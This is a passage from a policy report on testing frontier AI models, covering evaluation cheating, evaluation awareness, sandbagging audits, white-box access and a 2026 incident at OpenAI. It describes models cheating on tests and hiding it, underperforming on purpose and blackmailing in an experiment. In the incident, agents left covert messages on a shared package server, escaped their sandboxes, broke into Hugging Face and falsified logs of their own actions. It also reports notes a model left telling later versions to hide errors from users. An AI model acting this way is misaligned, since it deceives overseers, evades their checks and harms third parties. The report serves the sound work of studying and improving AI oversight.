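Even a success may not show that a model has the intended skill, because the model can finish a task by exploiting a fault in the test. AISI began checking for this and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards, so testers have to read or scan the full record of each run.

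METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, ran into a severe version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In its post on the evaluation, METR (2026) gives three results that differ only in how it scored the cheating:

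| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate for Sol is about 24 times the lowest. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If the highest is right, Sol could do work that would take a person nearly seven weeks full-time.

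None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes rewards the model for finding the answer key. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

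METR, an independent tester, considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores from other tests that OpenAI had run and shared.

### Models that recognise a test

Cheating on tests makes a model's abilities hard to measure. Its behaviour after testing is also hard to predict, because a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may behave well only while the test lasts.

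A test environment can reveal a lot about the testers to the model being tested. In an experiment AISI reported in April 2026, it put an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed-off part of its research system and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

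AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage in four frontier models. A fuller abstract of the paper adds that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could tell a test from real use when asked. The lower rate therefore offers little reassurance, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a statement quoted by NPR, writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

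As *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* argues, alignment tests reassure only to the extent that the model can't reliably distinguish them from real use. More realistic tests can reduce this problem, but a responsible tester makes sure that nothing terrible can happen in a test, while in real use something terrible may be possible. That difference is hard to remove, and a capable model could look for it.

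AISI's work in 2026 shows how hard it is to make a test both realistic and safe. The July test was realistic by accident because the agent had access to the live internet, and real people received malicious files. Even then, AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The Astra test was a safer simulation, but AISI names "simulation awareness" as the test's main limitation, since Astra may have spotted signs that the environment was artificial. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

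Different tests can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. In AISI's simulation, Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, the more serious kind of misbehaviour was roughly half as common with Astra as with Sol.

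According to the LessWrong post, this pattern is a sign that OpenAI trained away particular faults without fixing their cause, and is hard to explain any other way. But some of the gap may come from skill, because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. Skill can't explain all of it, because Astra also took more of the unsanctioned steps that lead up to an attack. Either way, an official who had seen only one of these tests would have misjudged how the two models compare.

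METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches this would probably also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional tests before release can't show which has happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### How much a clean result is worth

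A developer may report that a model passed 97% of its alignment tests. *Calibrating alignment evals*, another LessWrong post, asks how small a misalignment such tests could detect. Without an answer, nobody can tell how much the 97% should reassure them.

How much a clean test result lowers the probability that a model is misaligned depends on the share of misaligned models the test catches. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 models (5%) are dangerously misaligned and that the test never raises a false alarm. If it catches half of the misaligned models, 25 of them pass along with 950 sound ones, so 25 of the 975 models that pass are misaligned, or 2.6%. If it catches nine in ten, 5 of the 955 that pass are misaligned, or 0.5%. If misaligned models always recognise the test and behave well, it catches none of them, and the probability after a clean result is still 5%.

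More tests help only if they miss misaligned models for different reasons. Three independent tests that each catch half of the misaligned models would together bring the 2.6% down to about 0.7%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others built the same way, and then the second and third tests add almost nothing.

False alarms barely change the value of a clean result, but they make a positive result much weaker evidence of misalignment. If 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned, a test that catches nine in ten of them but also flags a tenth of the sound models will flag 45 misaligned models and 95 sound ones, so about two alarms in three are false. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 AISI researchers complained that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.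 In a well-known Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed a fictional user who planned to shut them down, after the researchers had closed off the milder options one by one. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, defended the experiment as a way to educate people about the risks. It shows that the models could resort to blackmail, but it is poor evidence of how often they would.

Testers can estimate a detection rate by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether colleagues find it, as AISI has done with sandbagging. The estimate may be too high, because planted faults could be easier to find than ones that arise in training. Nobody knows whether the detection rate for dangerous misalignment in a real frontier model is closer to 90% or to zero.

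A clean result still has some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Such evidence will weaken as models get better at recognising tests.

### What better testing could fix

Bigger budgets, longer access and helpful-only models would all bring scores closer to a model's real ability. This is the easiest of the problems to solve, and it mostly requires money and the companies' consent. These changes would do little about evaluation awareness, because a model with more time to work also has more time to detect that it is being tested.

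More realistic tests would help with that, and past incidents are a good source of them. AISI says information from earlier incidents was valuable in assessing Astra. But a test based on a known failure is designed to find that failure, and AISI calls detecting new kinds "an urgent and open technical question". The most realistic material is the record of what a company's own staff ask a model to do, like the coding tasks OpenAI used for its simulation. A government tester doesn't have this record unless the company shares it.

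Comparing models from several companies avoids some of the problems with absolute scores. If AISI's set-up lowers every model's score equally, the ranking is still correct. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gives officials a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can download an ability that a few companies now control.

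AISI also compares models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. These estimates help a government plan, though those for longer tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI also notes that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so tests with a fixed cap may hide part of the progress they are meant to track.

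Testing can also continue after release, when there is no launch date to meet. Some failures appear only after release or when a company uses the model itself. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged only later, under monitoring. It concludes that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main means of control.

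By the time later tests find a problem, however, customers may already have the model. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, when AISI published its Zero Energy results. OpenAI could still have tightened those safeguards or withdrawn the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do either once people have downloaded it.

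## What access to the weights adds

Access to a model's weights lets a tester retrain the model, calculate which inputs will make it fail, watch its internal activity and compare the internals of two versions, none of which is possible for a tester who can only send queries. Experiments so far suggest that retraining is the most useful of these techniques, and a company can allow it without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

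### What a tester can do

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, the tester can train it on a handful of full answers to such questions, then ask new ones. A model that now answers competently almost certainly had the knowledge already, since a handful of examples can't teach it chemistry. Retraining can also damage a model, so a poor answer is hard to interpret. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for tests of this kind, therefore measures a retrained model's general ability as well as how readily it gives harmful answers.

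Gradients make the search for failures much faster. A tester can use them to calculate which pixels to change to make a sign-recognition program mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, rather than trying changes at random. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have found ways round this. The inputs they find can make a model answer a request it normally refuses, and often look like gibberish that a person writing test questions would never think of.

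A tester can read a model's activations with a classifier, known as a probe. She might train the probe on activations recorded while the model plays an honest character and then a dishonest one, and run it while the model takes a test. A high score from the probe would suggest that the model is answering dishonestly. In a technique called steering, she can also change the activations, for instance by adding a pattern associated with honesty, to see whether the answers change.

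Comparing a model's checkpoints, or saved versions, helps investigators find out when and why it changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a financial advice firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can compare checkpoints and test whether poisoned training data caused the change. A regulator that can only query the model sees the bad advice but has to infer the cause, and the company may have updated the model in the meantime without telling anyone.

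### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues made the case for access to the weights in 2024. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester who can only query it has to guess which ones matter. Her guesses bias the result, and a developer who knows her questions can train the model to pass her test without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model produced the answer.

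White-box access only adds techniques, since a tester with the weights can still send queries. Casper and colleagues also point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. They use a large number of queries to estimate a gradient that someone with the weights could compute directly. White-box tests are therefore worth doing even on a model that customers will only query.

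In 2024 the evidence that access to a model's weights improves testing was uneven. Gradient attacks clearly worked best against image systems, but Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some of the most effective attacks on language models came from people writing prompts by hand. They also described the tools for interpreting a model's internals as imperfect.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) has since strengthened the case for giving testers access to the weights. It compares attacks that alter a model's weights or activations with attacks that use only its ordinary inputs. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back. A tester who tampers with a model can therefore learn something about its resistance to input attacks she hasn't tried. This makes tampering useful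 for testing closed models too, even though their users can't alter the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box tests work on any model, whatever is inside it. This is an advantage for governments because an official comparing five companies' models can put the same questions to all of them, but would need to train a new probe for each.

### Can testers catch a model that underperforms?

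UK AISI has tried several of these techniques on models that hid their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests (sandbagging), and the blue team tried to identify which ones. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each of the two sandbagging models and at 50% or less for each of the other three.

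In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and use probes, but it couldn't retrain them. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. The table shows the team's overall estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really did | Without retraining | With retraining |
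|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing wrong | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing wrong | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing wrong | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing by coin toss would have got two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

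Prompting misled the team most. They tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a model that was holding back to improve more than a sound one, but sound models often improved just as much. Reading the answers also misled them. Yew was a padded copy of the team's small, trusted reference model. The padding made it look bigger, so the team expected it to be more capable and became suspicious when it performed no better than the reference.

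The probes did better. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the scores. It had some reason for doubt, because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, a harmless habit the red team had added to confuse them, and they didn't work on Oak at all.

Retraining worked best. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. The researchers later found that the same would have worked on Oak, but the blue team ran out of time before it could retrain any model on the hacking test.

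False positives remained a problem. Baobab was not holding back, but it gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions after the same kind of training, so the team continued to suspect it. A gain can also overstate how much a model was holding back. Oak improved by about 35 points on the hacking test, although it had been holding back only about 13.

The example also has to come from the right test. Training Cedar on one task raised its scores on others, because it was underperforming almost everywhere, but training Oak on tasks other than hacking didn't change its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore performance in any of them either.

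Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers use this kind of retraining before they test for dangerous abilities. That would suit a government that only wants to know what a model can do, because it could retrain every model and record the best score without deciding whether the model had been underperforming on purpose. The result is discouraging for a government that wants to know whether a model behaves as intended, because the blue team couldn't reliably tell deliberate underperformance from ordinary weakness. Testers may also have no correct answers to train on for some tasks, such as open-ended research.

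A study with one blue team and five models is too small to give a reliable detection rate. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they may not resemble any real case of sandbagging. A model that underperformed deliberately, without being trained to, might be easier to catch because its written reasoning could show signs of the strategy, but it might also resist retraining.

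The blue team had a fairly realistic amount of time. Its 240 person-hours come to seven and a half working days for four people, similar to the longest period UK AISI is known to have had with an unreleased model. The blue team had to examine five models in that time, but it didn't also have to test them for biological and cyber risks.

### Do interpretability tools help in practice?

Tools for reading a model's internals have since had a larger trial. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests or a habit of flattering the user. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

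With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The three best tools were all black-box, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering the models towards honesty was the worst option, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

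Sometimes a tool found good evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the same tool helped the agent detect a model's bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the tool, and 15 with either of two black-box tools.

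These results weaken the claim that governments need white-box access to find hidden behaviour, at least with today's tools, but they don't settle it. A skilled person might use the tools better than a small AI model did, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. The agent also couldn't retrain the models, and retraining was the technique that worked best in UK AISI's contest.

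AuditBench also suggests that before governments ask for weights, they could ask for more control over the model than a normal chat window gives. The best black-box tools need this control. For instance, the tester must be able to write the start of the model's answer or get the model to write the user's next message. A company can allow this without revealing anything about the model's internals.

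### Objections and safeguards

The obvious objection to sharing weights is theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals, and the company has no way to get the weights back. A second concern is that even limited access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. They also worry that evaluators who work with several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

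Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own employees may be more likely to do that, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a good answer to the concern about know-how but a weaker one to the concern about theft, because researchers who change jobs don't normally take the model with them.

There are three main ways to reduce these risks. The first is a secure interface, where the weights stay on the company's servers and the tester sends instructions for what to do with them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and say it permits every white-box technique they discuss except copying the weights. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in a similar way. A more flexible interface would be harder to secure, because a tester could use some harmless-looking outputs to reconstruct the weights. Companies would need a way to object to particular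 requests, and somebody would have to settle the disputes.

Testers can also work at the company's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants. This gives them more freedom than working through an interface, but it takes up the time of company staff, who may have little experience hosting such visits. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

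The third option is for testers to develop their methods on a mock model and submit them to the company, which runs the experiments on the real one. This probably protects the weights best, but the government has to trust that the company used the right model and reported everything. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of audit that could rule out serious deception by the company, but say it isn't feasible yet.

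Companies can also object that the tools are too immature to justify the risk. Given the AuditBench results, this is a fair objection to probes and steering, but it is much less convincing for fine-tuning, which worked in UK AISI's contest and which a company can offer through an interface.

### What governments can learn from open-weight models

Governments already have white-box access to some capable models, because anyone can download the weights. They can test these models without the developer's permission or a launch deadline. America's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, several of which are open-weight, and publish the results.

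In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based chips. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was level with American models only two months old. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included private ones that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on.

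Eight months is a substantial gap. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about twelve times as high.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on what the tests measure. In December 2025, UK AISI cited outside data that put the gap at 4 to 8 months. For hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the July gap means the leading closed models can handle hacking tasks roughly two to three times as long as the leading open-weight models can.

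CAISI's published evaluations make little use of white-box access. Having the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro let CAISI run the model under conditions it chose, but the results are benchmark scores that it could have obtained through queries. The same is true of its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Work on the internals of open-weight models is more common in research such as UK AISI's contest, which used models from Meta and the French company Mistral. UK AISI has published its versions of the models so that others can repeat the experiments.

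Some of what officials learn this way carries over to closed models. Staff can practise techniques on an open-weight model before they get a few days with an unreleased one. They can also use it to develop attacks that may work on closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from an open-weight model.

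Findings about one model's internals are much less likely to transfer to another model. A probe trained on DeepSeek's activations can't simply be used on Claude's, and even a tool that works well on open-weight models may fail on a closed one. In AuditBench, auditing success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Weights come without the training data or records of how the developer rewarded the model. Officials also can't use an open-weight model to study an ability that only the leading closed models have.

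## What can be seen only during training and internal use

Training records can show why a model misbehaves, because they preserve what it tried and what its maker rewarded. A company's own use of a model shows how it behaves in real work before customers get it. Government testers who get a finished model for a week usually have neither kind of evidence. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what they can miss.

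### What training records contain

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The company can keep a record of each attempt, called a rollout, with the model's written reasoning, its actions and its reward. From a rollout, the company might learn that a model got full marks on a programming task by finding the answer online, and therefore that training had taught the model to look for answers.

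Training makes a huge number of small adjustments to a model's weights, and nobody can recover those adjustments from the finished weights. Two models may cheat equally often for different reasons. One may have learned to cheat from a single faulty dataset, which the company can remove, and the other from weak incentives spread over hundreds of tasks, which are much harder to fix.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should study the training run as well as the model, by testing checkpoints, inspecting training data and reviewing the developer's decisions. Apollo tests models for scheming and intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

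Testing checkpoints may reveal a tendency that later tests would not show. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. When the instructions gave the model no goal and no nudge, the released version schemed half as often as the early one. When the instructions strongly nudged it towards a goal, the two versions did not differ significantly. Someone who tested only the released model would not know that the tendency had once been stronger, or that later training had reduced it in one setting but not the other.

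Some warning signs also appear in experimental models that may never be released. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. It also reports that, during training, models reason about how they will earn rewards.

Inspecting the training data can show whether misbehaviour was rewarded. Testing a checkpoint shows only that the model schemes in the test. If the same scheming reasoning appears in training rollouts that earned high rewards, the company was reinforcing it, which is much more worrying.

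A review of the company's decisions would cover failed training runs. When a run goes wrong, a developer may return to an earlier checkpoint, change the data or the scoring, and try again. The finished model is built only from the versions the developer kept. Each change may be sensible, but Apollo worries that many rounds of such changes will select for models whose faults don't show.

Suppose a developer has a fault it can't fix and a test that misses the fault one time in ten. If it tries ten changes and tests after each, there is a 65% chance that at least one version passes, assuming the results are independent. An outsider who sees only the version that passed would think the chance of a miss was 10%.

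Companies have shared a little of this evidence before. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of a model and about how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model may learn to hide its aims behind innocent-looking reasoning without giving them up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, but thought the model might be able to reason about misaligned goals without writing that reasoning down.

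### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that all the sandboxes shared.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents in the names of folders on that server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had exposed on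 the internet, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems to break in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

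The problems had started two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent couldn't reach files on the internet that it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to get out through the package server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server, helped by information they had left for each other. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then. A monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

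After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

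The records also show how training encouraged this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a weakness that let it reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, although the site had no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI thinks the message boards grew out of legitimate training with an official collaboration tool, which taught agents that working together is useful.

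Impossible tasks made things worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### What outside investigators needed to see

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out a joint investigation at OpenAI's offices over six days. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

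The agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online, but METR found that they mainly wanted to know how ExploitGym's scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the secret codes, or "flags", that prove success in the test, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the codes the wrong way. As METR understands it, the agents attacked another company partly to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on. An official who saw only the stolen files would probably have concluded that the agents wanted the answers.

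More complete data also helped the investigators correct their mistakes. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the earlier set. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

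Even these records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified a record of their own actions, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases METR found were small experiments. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

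Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it misled the investigators. In one case, it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. A government with access to training records would have even more data to read, and would need a lot of computing power and a model it trusted to read it.

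The investigators couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn from use. Redwood Research notes that the agreed scope excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the question of how training had produced the behaviour. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did in July, but not OpenAI's explanation, which is based on its training records.

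### Could a test of the finished model have caught it?

Apollo published its argument on 5 July, before the incident became public. It claims that testing a final checkpoint won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, though it says it is "very uncertain" how much easier scheming is to detect during training. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it hides its misbehaviour competently and testers can't understand its reasoning.

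OpenAI's agents met neither condition. They wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer. By Apollo's criteria, a test of the finished model could have exposed them, and UK AISI's tests did find similar behaviour in related models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that in at least half of its attempts to cheat in those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cheated most often by attacking a system other than the target, which is what happened to Hugging Face.

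A typical government test would probably still have missed the scale of the problem. Agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more time to work, and the board existed only because many agents shared a server. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them joined the board. At that rate, if runs are independent, a tester who did ten runs would have a 54% chance of seeing no agent join.

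The behaviour would have been even rarer if the model had been tested as customers would use it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products. A tester who wants to find the tendency therefore needs the model without those instructions and software.

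The more basic obstacle is that OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model, so a government that tests models shortly before release would never have received it.

Access to checkpoints does not guarantee that testers will find every problem either. On 9 July, while OpenAI's agents were using the board, Apollo Research reported on a test of Sol that included comparisons with pre-release checkpoints. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baselines. Yet according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Sol had left notes during training that told later versions to hide errors from the user. Apollo's conclusion may still be right, since such notes are not a catastrophic plot and Sol played a small part in the attack. But the notes would have been hard to find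 without the training records.

The incident therefore supports a narrower claim than Apollo's. A good test could have detected the tendency to cheat, but the training records could have revealed it up to two months earlier and helped explain it. Access to those records helps only if someone searches them, since OpenAI had them and didn't recognise the pattern until it went back through millions of rollouts.

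Tests of the model could also show things that the records can't. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* suggests telling the research model that staff will watch it closely. If it then misbehaves less, it probably knew that staff would disapprove. Another proposed experiment puts it in charge of beds at a simulated hospital with a fixed occupancy target, to see how much harm it would do to meet the target. Rollouts record what the model did in the situations it met, so they give little evidence of how it would act in a hospital.

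### Opening training records to outsiders

AISI has written that more sophisticated testing would cover a model's whole life, including the point in training when it overtakes the previous best model. Companies have good reason to be careful about allowing this, because training records are among their most valuable secrets.

Apollo distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk and those that can be stated in a sentence. Training data is mostly the first kind, so a company can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. A clever change to the training algorithm is the second kind, and an evaluator who has understood it can't forget it. Companies usually rely on nondisclosure agreements to protect such secrets.

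An outside evaluator could start with less sensitive material. Apollo suggests old training runs, or just the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The evaluator could also send the company questions for a model to answer about each rollout and get back only the scores, though she would probably need to see some of the data to write good questions. This work can go on while training continues, so it need not delay a release, whereas each extra day spent testing the final model delays it by a day.

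### Risks before release

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and the events of 2026 strongly support this. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, with weaker safeguards than customers would get. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes several risks: an employee could misuse the model or give its weights to a foreign government, criminals could steal the weights, or the model could cause harm on its own, as happened to Hugging Face.

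Companies increasingly use their models to write the code for their research, so a model could do subtle harm by hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a false lead. If the research concerned the safety of the next model, that model could inherit a fault from the current one. A test of the next model might detect the fault but would be unlikely to reveal where it came from.

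The public knows about such problems largely because companies choose to report them. Transformer reports that OpenAI had pulled back another unreleased model after it ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and hacked its way onto the internet to post them. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If that number is even roughly right, outsiders had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

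*Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 as the first systematic study of what unreleased models could get away with inside the companies that made them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part and shared information about how they use such models internally. Anthropic also let a METR tester work inside the company. The report concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on company computers without permission, but made too many mistakes to keep a larger one going against a company that was looking for it.

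A test of the model can't measure opportunity, which depends on what the company's agents have permission to do and who is watching them. The same model could be fairly safe in one company and dangerous in another, but a test on the government's own machines would give the same result for both.

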